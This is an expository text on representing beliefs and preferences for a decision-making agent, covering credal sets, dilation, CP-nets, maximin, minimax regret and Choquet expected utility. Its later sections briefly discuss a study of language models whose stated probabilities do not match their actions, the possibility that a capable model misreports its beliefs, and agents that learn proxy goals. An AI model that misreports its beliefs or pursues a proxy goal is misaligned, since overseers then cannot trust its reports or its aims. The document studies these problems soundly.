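The agent may have no degrees of belief, only some judgements that one event is more likely than another. Lehmann's *Generalized Qualitative Probability* gives an example with three coins. Coin 1 is fair. The biases of coins 2 and 3 are unknown, except that coin 2 lands heads more often than coin 3. Someone betting on heads may be undecided between coins 1 and 2 and between coins 1 and 3, yet prefer coin 2 to coin 3. No complete ranking allows this, because if coin 1 tied with both of the others, they would tie with each other.

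A set of probabilities also yields comparisons of this sort. *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* argues that if one event is less likely than another under every probability in the set, it is reasonable to conclude that the first event is less likely. Beliefs A and B rank every pair of single states differently, but under both, a minor fault is less likely than not and a serious fault is no more likely than not.

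Lehmann derives comparisons of plausibility from bets. One event is at least as plausible as another if the owner would be at least as happy to bet on it, whatever the prizes. The condition must hold for all prizes because Lehmann rejects Savage's assumption that someone who prefers to bet on one event for one pair of prizes will prefer it for all others. A person may have a reliable estimate of one event's probability and only a vague idea of a second event's. She could rationally bet on the second event for a small sum and on the first for a large sum.

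The agent revises a set of comparisons by keeping only those between events that lie within what it has learned. It represents ignorance as a missing comparison rather than a tie. But there are too many comparisons to ask anyone for all of them, since ten states produce 1,024 events and 523,776 pairs of events. Friedman and Halpern prove that an agent can start from an ordering of the states alone and extend it to a decomposable measure without making any comparison that decomposability doesn't force. If the owner considers a sound update likelier than a minor fault and a minor fault likelier than a serious one, this extension leaves open whether the update is more likely to be sound than faulty, so a designer who needs that comparison has to ask the owner for it.

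The following table shows each representation before and after updating on the vendor's admission. The rows start from different information, so they are not translations of one another.

| Representation | Sound | Minor fault | Serious fault | Minor fault after the news | Serious fault after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs A and B | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.38 | 0.33, 0.63 |
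| Possibility (by division) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rank | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Belief and upper bound | 0.6, 0.7 | 0, 0.4 | 0, 0.4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Comparisons | most likely | between | least likely | more likely | less likely |

A credal set of ten measures needs ten times the storage of one measure. When there are many states, any of these representations has to use independence between facts to stay manageable. That works only if the conditioning rule supports a workable notion of independence. For possibility measures with numerical degrees, this is a good reason to condition by division rather than by the simpler rule.

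### When evidence widens every range

Under a single probability measure, if some news would make an event more likely, the opposite news would make it less likely. With a credal set, the range of probabilities for an event can widen whatever the agent learns, which is called *dilation*.

Suppose the vendor has released two builds of the update, one sound and one faulty, and has sent each customer one of them at random. The agent's copy is build 1 or build 2 with probability one half each. The agent has little idea which build is the sound one, so its credal set includes every probability p from 0.1 to 0.9 that it is build 1. For any p, the probability that the agent's own copy is sound is

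$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12.$$

All members of the set agree on exactly one half. The agent then reads the build number on its copy.

| | Copy is sound, before reading | After reading "build 1" | After reading "build 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Range over the whole set | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Reading either number replaces a precise probability with a range of 0.1 to 0.9, which can change what the agent does. Suppose any fault would be serious, so installing now has utility 10 without a fault and 0 with one, and the owner adds a bonus of 1 for installing today. Before reading the number, the agent expects 6 from installing and 5 from waiting. Afterwards, the lowest expected utility of installing is 2, so an agent that uses maxmin expected utility waits. The agent knows in advance that either number will make it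 switch from installing to waiting, so judged by its current beliefs, it would do better not to look.

Dilation has led researchers to look for other updating rules, including rules that narrow ranges, which *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies. Gong and Meng show that the alternatives also have problems. They use a puzzle in which one of three prisoners, A, B and C, will go free, each with probability one third. A guard who cannot lie, and who won't tell A his own fate, names either B or C as condemned. Nobody knows which name the guard would choose if A were the one going free. If the guard names B, A's chance of going free dilates from exactly one third to a range from 0 to one half under the generalized Bayes rule. It becomes exactly one half under Dempster's rule, and 0 under the Geometric rule, which keeps only the weight on sets that lie wholly within the new evidence.

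By symmetry, the last two answers would be the same if the guard named C. Under Dempster's rule, A's chance of living therefore rises to one half whichever prisoner the guard names, and an agent that bets on its beliefs can lose money for certain. Before the guard speaks, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A dies. Afterwards, it will pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A lives. It has then spent $1.05 on two tickets that together pay exactly $1.

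A guaranteed loss is worse than a wide range, and the wide range seems right in the case of the two builds. The probability of one half came from the vendor's random allocation. Once the agent knows which build it has, the allocation no longer matters, and the agent can rely only on its poor information about which build is sound. The generalized Bayes rule is therefore a sensible default. The harm in the example came from combining it with a choice rule based only on the worst case, so a designer worried about dilation should reconsider the choice rule first. Gathering evidence about which build is sound also helps, since even weak evidence would shrink the range.

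### Grades, partial orders and criteria

A designer choosing how to represent tastes has to decide which changes of scale should leave the agent's choices unchanged, which matters less for beliefs. Expected utility allows only positive affine transformations.

With verbal grades, the owner assigns each consequence a word from an ordered list such as "terrible", "poor", "acceptable", "good" and "excellent". A program may code these words as 1 to 5 or as 1, 2, 10, 50 and 1,000, and the choice makes no difference if the decision rule uses only their order. Grades are easy to obtain, but they can lose distinctions between consequences. With five words for the seven consequences in the update example, the owner must give some of them the same grade. If she calls both waiting and a minor fault found in testing "acceptable", the agent will treat them as equally good.

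A partial order lets the owner leave pairs of consequences unranked. She might prefer a restart at night to one by day, and an hour's delay to a day's delay, without ranking a daytime restart against a day's delay. The agent stores her comparisons and those that follow by transitivity, so there are no numbers to rescale. The agent then needs a way to choose between unranked acts.

If the owner has several distinct goals, the designer can give each consequence a vector of scores, for example for security, lost working time and the safety of files. Suppose the agent ranks one sure consequence above another only when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The designer can then rescale each criterion separately in any way that preserves its order. Once the agent averages scores over uncertain states, the designer can rescale each criterion only by a positive affine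 transformation. If the agent adds the criteria together, doubling the scores on just one can change its choices, because that doubles the criterion's weight. Lexicographic utility needs no weights because it compares the criteria in a fixed order of priority.

Separate criteria can also save space. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a robot that cares about 20 yes-or-no attributes. Storing a utility for every combination takes 2²⁰ entries, about a million. If how much the robot values each attribute doesn't depend on the others, 40 entries are enough.

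### Conditional preference networks

People's tastes for one attribute often depend on another. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) designed a compact format for such tastes, the *conditional preference network*. For each attribute, the owner names the other attributes, called its parents, that affect her preference. She then orders the attribute's values for each combination of the parents' values. Each ordering holds all else being equal. In one of their examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and prefers white wine with fish soup but red wine with vegetable soup.

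The update agent's owner might make four statements:

- A patched machine is better than an unpatched one.
- A restart at night is better than a restart by day.
- If the restart is by day, a warning message is better than silence.
- If the restart is at night, silence is better than a warning message.

The restart time is the parent of the message. These four statements replace a ranking of eight outcomes, which would involve 28 pairs. To compare two outcomes, the agent looks for a chain of changes from one to the other in which each step alters a single attribute and improves the outcome according to one of the statements. From "patched, day, silence" it can add a message, move the restart to the night, and then remove the message, so "patched, night, silence" is better than where it started.

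No such chain connects "patched, day, message" with "unpatched, night, silence". The first has better security and the second has a better restart time, and the owner has not said which matters more. Boutilier and colleagues leave such pairs unranked on purpose. All-else-equal statements are easy to make because the owner doesn't have to decide on trade-offs. An agent that needs the trade-offs must ask the owner for them, for example as weights.

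Finding the best outcome is quick when the network has no cycles, meaning that no attribute depends on itself through a chain of parents. The agent sets the attributes without parents to their best values and works down the network, in time proportional to its size. Comparing two given outcomes is much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that it is NP-hard even without cycles, so no known method is fast in every case. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014) that with cycles the comparison is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder still. Boutilier and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each action leads to, so it only has to find the best feasible outcome. An uncertain agent that uses the network as its utility scale in GEU has to compare particular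 consequences repeatedly, which is the harder problem. If there are only a handful of attributes, it can store all the answers in advance.

### Putting likelihood and value on one scale

Some decision rules compare a degree of plausibility directly with a degree of utility. They depend on the *commensurability assumption*, that both lie on a common scale, so that "fairly likely" can be ranked against "fairly good".

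The pessimistic rule of possibility theory is an example. With π(s) for the possibility of state s, and utilities between 0 and 1, the value of an act a is

$$V(a)=\min_{s}\ \max\{1-\pi(s),\ u(a(s))\}.$$

A bad consequence lowers the value of an act only to the extent that the state in which it occurs is possible. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, show that this rule is not purely qualitative, even though it uses only comparisons. They construct two encodings of utility that rank the consequences in the same order but reverse the choice between two acts.

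The same thing happens in the update example. The three states again have possibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Each row of the table below codes the consequences in the same order as the original utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10.

| Code for the seven consequences, worst to best | Install now | Test first | Wait | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | test first |
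| 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | install now |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95, 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.85 | wait |

The states and the consequences are each ranked in the same order throughout. The agent's choice changes only because the two orderings interleave differently. A designer who codes "acceptable" as 0.5 because it is the middle word of five has therefore decided between testing, installing and waiting without noticing.

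*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013), which supports such rules, calls the assumption "strong" and points out that classical utility theory makes it too. But the classical theory also provides a way to justify it. When the owner says that waiting is as good as an even chance of the best and worst consequences, her answer links a utility to a probability. *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (2013) applies this idea to possibility theory. It argues that trading off uncertainty against utility requires the two to be comparable, and represents the utility of a consequence as a pair of degrees from the uncertainty scale. The pair describes a gamble between the best and worst consequences that the owner finds as good as the consequence itself. This method requires her to answer questions about gambles, which verbal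 grades were supposed to avoid.

Fargier and Perny avoid the assumption with what they call a lifting rule. It ranks one act at least as high as another if the first is at least as likely to match or beat the second as the second is to match or beat the first. Installing does better than testing when the update is sound and worse when it has a fault. Since a sound update has possibility 1 and a fault only 0.5, the agent prefers to install, under every code in the table. But it would do so even if a serious fault destroyed the machine, because the ranking doesn't depend on how bad the worse consequence is. For an agent that can do real damage, it is better to ask the owner a few questions about gambles than to adopt a rule that makes them unnecessary.

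### Getting the inputs from people and language models

Designers have long had tables that translate words for likelihood into numbers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies of human usage into one such table. "Very likely" is 0.85, "quite likely" 0.72, "somewhat likely" 0.59, "unlikely" 0.20 and "very unlikely" 0.12. Some neighbouring phrases have almost the same value, such as "quite unlikely" at 0.245 and "rather unlikely" at 0.225. The figures are averages over many people, so when one owner says "unlikely", an agent would do better to store an interval around 0.2 or a place in an ordering than the number itself.

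This caution applies even more when a language model does the translating. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models order probability words much as people do but assign higher values to both positive and negative expressions. An agent can therefore rely more on a model's ordering of the words than on its numbers, which favors possibility measures or ranks over a single probability. To turn confidence into words, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses averages from human studies to choose a hedge that matches the model's measured confidence in its answer.

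Language models can also supply probability ranges. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) attaches several small trained modules to one fixed model and treats their different answers as a credal set, which gives each candidate answer a lower and an upper probability. The system discards an answer only when another is more probable under every distribution in the set, and it commits when a single answer remains. If the modules agree, it gives the most probable answer. The designer doesn't have to invent a confidence threshold. However, the modules share the same underlying model and may all be wrong where it is wrong, so a narrow range can reflect a shared error.

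The main difficulty with tastes is the number of questions needed to elicit them. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, put a language model between bidders and an auction for bundles of goods. The bidders describe what they want in ordinary language. In simulations, the best design reached nearly efficient outcomes with a fifth of the queries that a classical method needs. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) goes further, for course allocation. A student writes a single statement of her tastes, and a language model answers all later questions about which of two schedules she prefers.

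These proxies save effort by filling gaps, which is dangerous when the owner's preferences have real gaps. If she has never considered whether she would accept a daytime restart for better security, the proxy will answer anyway, and the agent can't tell the invented answer from one she gave. The proxy should at least be able to reply that her statement doesn't settle the matter. The same problem affects attempts to measure a language model's preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks models to choose between two outcomes and allows only "A" or "B". It repeats each question with the options in a different order and records how often the model picks each. An even split may hide a missing preference, as Benavoli and colleagues showed for people.

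### Whether a model's stated beliefs match its actions

If an agent gets its probabilities by asking a language model, the designer needs to know whether the answers are related to how the model decides. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to check this without knowing the model's utilities.

They used four medical tasks. Two used real patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used models of children's illnesses built by a paediatric expert. For each case, they asked a language model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation that did not include this answer, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions.

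If the stated probability is the belief behind the model's actions, it should pass two tests. First, it should reflect everything the model knows about the patient that bears on the decision. Suppose that among patients to whom the model gives a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, those it diagnoses are ill more often than those it clears. Then the model has used information that its stated probability leaves out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift consistently towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when it behaves like some agent that holds the stated belief and tends, with some randomness, to choose actions of higher expected utility.

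All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but to different degrees. Adding the model's action to its stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and 5 to 6 per cent for the others, though for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and DeepSeek the average improvement was not clearly different from zero. Correcting the stated probabilities for miscalibration did not remove the failures. The models did better on the second test. Choices clearly tracked stated beliefs in nine combinations, and in six the evidence was compatible with at least a weak connection. Only Llama on the fever task violated the condition.

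Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. A patient's overall chance of illness should equal the average of the chances given each value of another attribute, weighted by that value's probability. The models typically violated this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor did, and those that did well on the tests of action did not reliably follow it more closely. A model's stated beliefs can therefore predict its actions fairly well without forming a proper probability measure, which gives a designer some reason to consider the weaker representations.

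The results support using stated probabilities as rough inputs after testing them on the task at hand. The models studied date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Passing the tests would not prove sincerity, since a sufficiently capable model could misreport its beliefs and act consistently with the false report. The study asked for only one number, which might explain some of the failures, though the study did not examine this. If a model in effect has a narrow range of probabilities for one patient and a wide range for another, it may report 0.3 for both but defer only on the second. Asking for a lower and an upper probability, and testing whether the pair accounts for the model's actions, would show whether the width of the range contains some of the missing information.

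The following table shows which representation fits the information a designer has. The designer can choose the representation of beliefs separately from that of tastes, unless the decision rule needs them on a common scale.

| Information available | Suitable representation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ample frequency data from similar cases | One probability measure | Doesn't record how much evidence lies behind it |
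| Sources or models that disagree | Set of probability measures | Dilation, and no learning from total ignorance |
| Words or an ordering for how possible each state is | Possibility measure | Small risks do not add up |
| Orders of magnitude for failures | Ranking function | Too coarse for probabilities of similar size |
| Testimony that supports a group of states | Belief function | Up to one weight per set of states, and rival updating rules |
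| Scattered judgements that one event is likelier than another | Partial order on events | Many events remain unranked |
| Answers to questions about gambles | Real-valued utility | Demanding for the owner |
| Verbal grades for outcomes | Ordered scale of grades | Some rules also need a link to the plausibility scale |
| Preferences between some pairs of outcomes | Partial order on consequences | Leaves some choices open |
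| Preferences that hold "all else being equal" | CP-net | No trade-offs, and slow comparisons |
| Separate scores for several goals | Vector of criteria | Needs weights or priorities to settle conflicts |

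## Choosing the operations that turn beliefs and tastes into a choice

After choosing the scales, the designer has to choose ⊗, ⊕ and the order on values. These three choices determine how the agent acts when it doesn't know the true state. Most well-known decision rules are particular combinations of them.

### Maximin

*Maximin* ranks acts by their worst consequence. The lowest utility is 0 for installing now, 3 for testing and 5 for waiting, so the agent waits. Chu and Halpern write the rule as a GEU template with only two degrees of plausibility, 0 for the impossible event and 1 for every other event. ⊕ takes the smaller of two values, 1 ⊗ u is u, and 0 ⊗ u is infinity, which never affects a minimum. For installing now, the formula returns the smallest of 10, 4 and 0.

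An agent that uses maximin behaves as if an opponent picked the state after seeing its choice. This makes sense if there is such an opponent, such as an attacker who looks for any weakness the agent leaves open. It can also make sense if the agent knows nothing about how likely the states are and its owner could not bear the worst outcome. Maximin's inputs are easy to obtain because it needs only a complete ordering of the consequences and works with verbal grades.

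The drawback is that evidence doesn't affect the choice. The agent waits even if the vendor's last ten thousand updates were all sound, and it would still wait if a sound update were worth 10,000 instead of 10. The choice also depends on which unlikely states the designer happens to list. Suppose she adds a state in which the disk fails and the utility is 0 whatever the agent does. All three acts then have a worst utility of 0, and the agent is indifferent among them.

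The Hurwicz criterion softens maximin by taking a weighted average of an act's worst and best consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The designer chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best consequence, and the worst gets 1 − α. In GEU terms, the value of an act is the pair of its lowest and highest utilities, and α affects only how these pairs are ordered. Installing scores 10α, testing 3 + 4α and waiting 5. The agent waits if α is below one half and installs if it is above, and all three acts tie at exactly one half. Testing is never the only best act, partly because the criterion leaves out all consequences between the worst and best, including those of the minor fault, where testing does best.

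### Maxmin expected utility

Maxmin expected utility judges each act by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability measures, just as maximin judges it by its lowest utility across states. With beliefs A and B, it again selects waiting. The template with pairs of numbers extends to any set of measures by using one number for each measure. The rule is ordinary expected utility when the set has one member, and maximin when the set contains every measure, because for each act some measure puts all its weight on that act's worst state.

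The designer therefore controls the agent's caution by choosing the set. Suppose the set contains belief A and all mixtures of A and B that give B at most a certain weight. If the limit is below 48 per cent, the agent installs. Between 48 and 82 per cent it tests, and above 82 per cent it waits. Only the mixture at the limit affects these choices, because both installing and testing do worse as B gets more weight. That mixture can determine what the agent does even if nobody believes it.

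Maxmin expected utility accounts for a common pattern of choice that no single probability measure fits. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black, which suggests they think red is more likely than black. They would also rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow, which suggests they think black is more likely than red. If $100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the lowest expected utility across the possible proportions is 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 2/3 for black or yellow, and 1/3 for red or yellow. An agent that picks the option with the highest of these values therefore makes both common choices, but this violates the sure-thing principle.

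The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the rule seems too pessimistic and describes two milder versions. One averages the lowest and highest expected utilities, as the Hurwicz criterion does with outcomes. The other takes a weighted average of the lowest expected utility and the expected utility under the agent's best estimate, where the weight on the second represents the agent's confidence in that estimate. If the best estimate is an even mixture of A and B, the update agent waits when its confidence is below about 35 per cent and tests when it is higher.

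Some caution of this kind is reasonable when the measures come from real sources and a failure would be serious. But designers should watch for the rule's bias toward predictable options. Waiting has the same expected utility on every measure, so adding measures never lowers its score, but it can lower and never raise the scores of installing and testing. An agent with very imprecise beliefs will therefore tend to choose the option with the most predictable result. For a maintenance program, that usually means doing nothing, which is acceptable only if doing nothing is safe.

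### Minimax regret

The *regret* of an act in a state is how far its utility falls below that of the best act available in that state. *Minimax regret* ranks acts by their largest regret, with the lowest ranked best. If the update is sound, installing is best, with utility 10, so waiting has a regret of 5. The table gives the regrets for the three original acts. It also shows what happens when the agent can switch to a rival product (R), which has utility 9 if the update has a serious fault and 0 otherwise.

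| Act | Sound | Minor fault | Serious fault | Largest regret | Serious fault, with R available | Largest regret, with R available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (install now) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| T (test first) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| W (wait) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| R (rival product) | 10 | 6 | – | – | 0 | 10 |

When choosing among the original acts, the agent tests, because the utility of testing is never far below that of the best act, whichever state is true. Chu and Halpern describe the rule as hedging one's bets. It suits an agent whose owner will compare the result with what the agent could have done and minds a missed benefit as much as an equal loss. The rule needs no probabilities, but it does need differences between utilities, so an owner who has supplied only verbal grades can't use it.

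Once R is available, the agent waits, although it has learned nothing new about the update and does not choose R, which has the highest regret. R changes the ranking of testing and waiting because it raises the best achievable utility in the state with a serious fault from 5 to 9. Minimax regret is therefore *menu-dependent*, meaning that its ranking of two acts can depend on the full set of acts open to the agent, called the *menu*. Expected utility, maximin and maxmin expected utility are not menu-dependent, since each scores an act independently of the others.

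Removing an act can have the same effect. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who is indifferent between three of her four actions, but who strictly prefers one of those three to another when the third is removed. No single preference relation can represent such choices. The agent needs a separate ranking for each menu, so its designer cannot store one ranking and reuse it when the options change. Menu dependence is also a security risk, because someone who can add options can steer the agent without giving it false information, by adding one it will never choose.

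This sensitivity has a limit, which Halpern and Leung (2013) include among the axioms for regret-based rules in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. A new act can change the ranking only if, in some state, it is strictly better than every existing act. The update agent can therefore ignore a new act unless it beats 10 for a sound update, 6 for a minor fault or 5 for a serious one. A defender of regret can add that the new options that matter carry relevant information, because they show what the agent could have achieved. That defence works best if the owner judges results by comparison, and is weak if she cares only about the state of her machine, since R does nothing to the machine unless the agent chooses it.

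### A plausibility measure without evidence

Minimax regret takes no beliefs as input, but the GEU formula requires a plausibility measure. Chu and Halpern construct one from the utilities. For each non-empty event X, let M(X) be the highest utility that any act on the menu achieves in any state in X, and let S be the set of all states. They define

$$\mathrm{Pl}(X)=e^{M(X)-M(S)},\qquad p\otimes u=u-\log p,$$

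with ⊕ as the minimum. The impossible event has plausibility 0, and 0 ⊗ u is infinity. The value of each act is then M(S) minus its largest regret, so ranking acts by value is the same as ranking them by regret.

On the original menu, the highest utilities are 10, 6 and 5. The plausibility is 1 for a sound update, e⁻⁴ (about 0.018) for a minor fault and e⁻⁵ (about 0.007) for a serious fault. The logarithm turns these back into 0, 4 and 5, the amounts added to the utilities. The value of installing is the smallest of 10 + 0, 4 + 4 and 0 + 5, which is 5. The same calculation gives 7 for testing and 5 for waiting.

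Adding R to the menu raises the plausibility of a serious fault from 0.007 to e⁻¹, about 0.37, although nothing has happened to make a fault more likely. The values become 1 for installing, 4 for testing, 5 for waiting and 0 for R. These plausibilities satisfy the definition of a plausibility measure, but they reflect how much is at stake in each state and change whenever the menu does. A programmer who stored them as the agent's beliefs and later updated them on evidence would get meaningless results. She should recompute them for each decision, or skip the template and calculate regret directly.

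*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) describes minimax choice as a game in which Nature picks a probability distribution over states and the agent picks a rule, possibly a randomized one. A related result in statistics is that if this game has an equilibrium, the agent's minimax choice maximizes expected utility for Nature's distribution, called the *least favourable prior*. This prior depends on the decision problem and the criterion, not on evidence. In the update example, one such prior for maximin gives probability 1 to the fault being serious, and waiting is then the best act.

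For minimax regret, the least favourable prior assigns probability one half to a sound update, one half to a serious fault and zero to a minor fault. An agent that may randomize minimizes its largest expected regret by installing with probability one sixth and testing otherwise, which lowers that regret from 3 to 2.5. Lim and Park suggest judging such rules, once data have come in, by asking whether it is reasonable to decide as if one held the updated prior. If the vendor admits to a fault, the updated prior assigns probability one to the fault being serious. Beliefs A and B put that probability at only 0.33 and 0.63, so an owner who accepts either has good reason to reject that prior.

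### Adding evidence to regret

An agent can combine evidence and regret by calculating the expected regret of each act under each of its probability measures, then choosing the act whose highest expected regret is lowest. On belief A, the expected regrets are 0.9 for installing, 2.3 for testing and 3.7 for waiting. On belief B, they are 3.1, 1.6 and 1.3. The highest values for the three acts are therefore 3.1, 2.3 and 3.7, so the agent tests. With the same beliefs and utilities, it waited under maxmin expected utility.

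Halpern and Leung give each measure a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one measure at 1. The agent multiplies each expected regret by the weight of its measure, then takes the highest result. If all weights are 1, this is ordinary minimax expected regret. As the weights of all measures but one fall towards 0, the rule approaches expected utility under the remaining measure. The update agent installs if belief B has a weight below about 0.74.

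After each observation, the agent multiplies each measure's weight by the probability that measure gave the observation, then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1. Suppose beliefs A and B are rival hypotheses about how the update turns out on machines like the owner's, with each machine an independent trial. One report of a sound update has probability 0.7 under A and 0.2 under B. The weight of B drops to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and the agent installs the update.

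Updating the measures one by one without weights would miss this. Halpern and Leung give the example of a robot that has fallen down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. It has broken either one or ten of them, depending on the height of the stairs, and has one probability measure for each case. A passer-by truthfully reports that the first 100 are intact. This is much more likely if only one is broken, but after conditioning, the first measure still assigns probability 1 to one broken cupcake, and the second still assigns probability 1 to ten. With weights, the weight on the second measure falls to about 0.39. The method is appropriate only if a stable process generates the observations. If each update came from a different team with different habits, past reports would be little help in deciding which measure to trust.

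Regret has also become a training objective for learning agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn a proxy goal, which matches the designer's goal during training but not afterwards. The paper proves that this problem can occur when training approximately maximizes expected value, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. Doing badly in a few rare situations can leave the average high, but it raises the largest regret. In simple grid worlds, current regret-based training methods were more robust to the problem than standard training on randomly varied environments, although they did not always find the policy with minimal regret.

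### Pessimistic and optimistic rules for verbal grades

If the owner has graded both possibility and utility in words on a common scale, the agent can use the two rules of possibility theory. Suppose the grades run from 0 to 4 and the three states have possibilities 4, 2 and 1. Installing has utility grades (4, 2, 0), testing has (3, 3, 1) and waiting has (2, 2, 2).

The pessimistic rule first subtracts each state's possibility from 4, which gives 0, 2 and 3. In each state, the agent takes the larger of this number and the option's utility. The smallest result over all states is the option's value. Installing gets 4, 2 and 3, for a value of 2. Testing gets 3 in every state, for a value of 3. Waiting gets 2, 2 and 3, for a value of 2. The agent chooses testing because it has the highest value.

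The optimistic rule takes the smaller of possibility and utility in each state, then takes the largest of these values. Installing scores 4, testing 3 and waiting 2, so the agent installs. Both rules fit the GEU template and make the decision problem additive.

*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* explains the attitude behind each rule. An act gets a high pessimistic value only if it has good consequences in every fairly plausible state, and a high optimistic value if it has a good consequence in at least one plausible state. The pessimistic rule is milder than maximin because a bad outcome in a barely possible state does little to lower an act's value. Testing has grade 1 if the fault is serious, but the agent disregards that state because its possibility is only 1. If every state were fully possible, the pessimistic rule would be the same as maximin and the agent would wait.

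The two rules belong to a larger family based on the *Sugeno integral*, which uses a median where expected utility uses an average. When an act has two possible consequences, its value is the median of three grades: the worse consequence, the better one, and the agent's confidence of getting the better one. For example, an act might have grade 4 if the update is sound and 0 otherwise. A pessimist measures confidence by necessity. Since a fault has possibility 2, the necessity of a sound update is 2, and the median of 0, 4 and 2 is 2. An optimist measures confidence by possibility, which is 4, so the value is 4. In both cases, a large benefit in one state cannot make up for a poor result in another as it can in a sum.

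For this reason, *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* presents the possibilistic rules as suited to decisions that the agent makes once. If it makes the same decision hundreds of times, gains compensate for losses, and an average describes the total better. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) says that the pessimistic rule is usually preferred because decision makers tend to be cautious. That reason is about people, and a designer needs one that applies to her agent. She has one if the agent works on the owner's only machine, where a failure does lasting damage. Optimism is sensible for choosing which repair to try on a disposable copy, where a failed attempt does little harm and the agent keeps the best result. Both rules give many acts the same value, which limits how finely the agent can distinguish between acts.

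The table below lists the templates for the rules so far. In the row for maxmin expected utility, p stands for a list of probabilities and u for a single utility.

| Rule | p ⊗ u | ⊕ | Higher value means | Choice | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | u, if p is not 0 | minimum | better worst outcome | wait | a real opponent, or an intolerable worst case |
| Maxmin expected utility | each p times u | addition, place by place | better lowest expected utility | wait | conflicting sources and a safe default act |
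| Minimax regret | u − log p | minimum | lower largest regret | test | an owner who compares results with missed alternatives |
| Pessimistic possibility | larger of 4 − p and u | minimum | no bad outcome in a plausible state | test | one-off decisions with graded inputs |
| Optimistic possibility | smaller of p and u | maximum | a good outcome in some plausible state | install | cheap, reversible attempts |

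### Choquet expected utility

Some measures of belief are numerical but don't add up, such as the belief functions that represent testimony about groups of states. *Choquet expected utility* (CEU) is the usual way to combine them with real-valued utilities. Let the utilities that an act a can yield be u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ, and let Xᵢ be the event that it yields at least uᵢ. If ν is the measure of belief, then

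$$\mathrm{CEU}(a)=u_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n}\nu(X_i)\,(u_i-u_{i-1}).$$

The agent starts with the utility it is sure to get. It then adds each further step up in utility, weighted by its belief that it will reach at least that level. If these beliefs, given by ν, form a probability measure, the result is ordinary expected utility.

The belief function for the update puts a weight of 0.6 on {sound} and none on any other subset of {sound, minor}. So the belief that installing yields at least 4 is 0.6, and so is the belief that it yields 10. The value of installing is therefore 0 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 6. The value of testing is 3 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.4, and the value of waiting is 5, so the agent installs the update.

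This rule is cautious too. Chu and Halpern cite a result by David Schmeidler, which implies that for a belief function, CEU is the lowest expected utility over all probability measures that give each event at least its degree of belief. Installing gets 6 because the worst such measure assigns the remaining 0.4 to the serious fault. The agent installs here, though it waited under maxmin expected utility with beliefs A and B, because the testimony puts the probability of a sound update at 0.6 or more. Choquet expected utility therefore suits a designer who has weighted testimony and wants the agent to assume the worst about whatever the testimony leaves open.

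The formula also works for a risk-averse agent with exact probabilities if ν(X) is a function r of the probability of X. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls one version risk-weighted expected utility, and it can account for the choices between large sums of money that Maurice Allais described. Let r square the probability, and let $0, $100 million and $500 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. The certain $100 million is worth 1, and the lottery with a 1 per cent chance of nothing is worth 0.99² + 0.1² ≈ 0.990. A 10 per cent chance of $500 million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, while an 11 per cent chance of $100 million is worth 0.11² ≈ 0.012. The agent therefore takes the certain sum in the first choice and the chance of the bigger prize in the second, as many people do.

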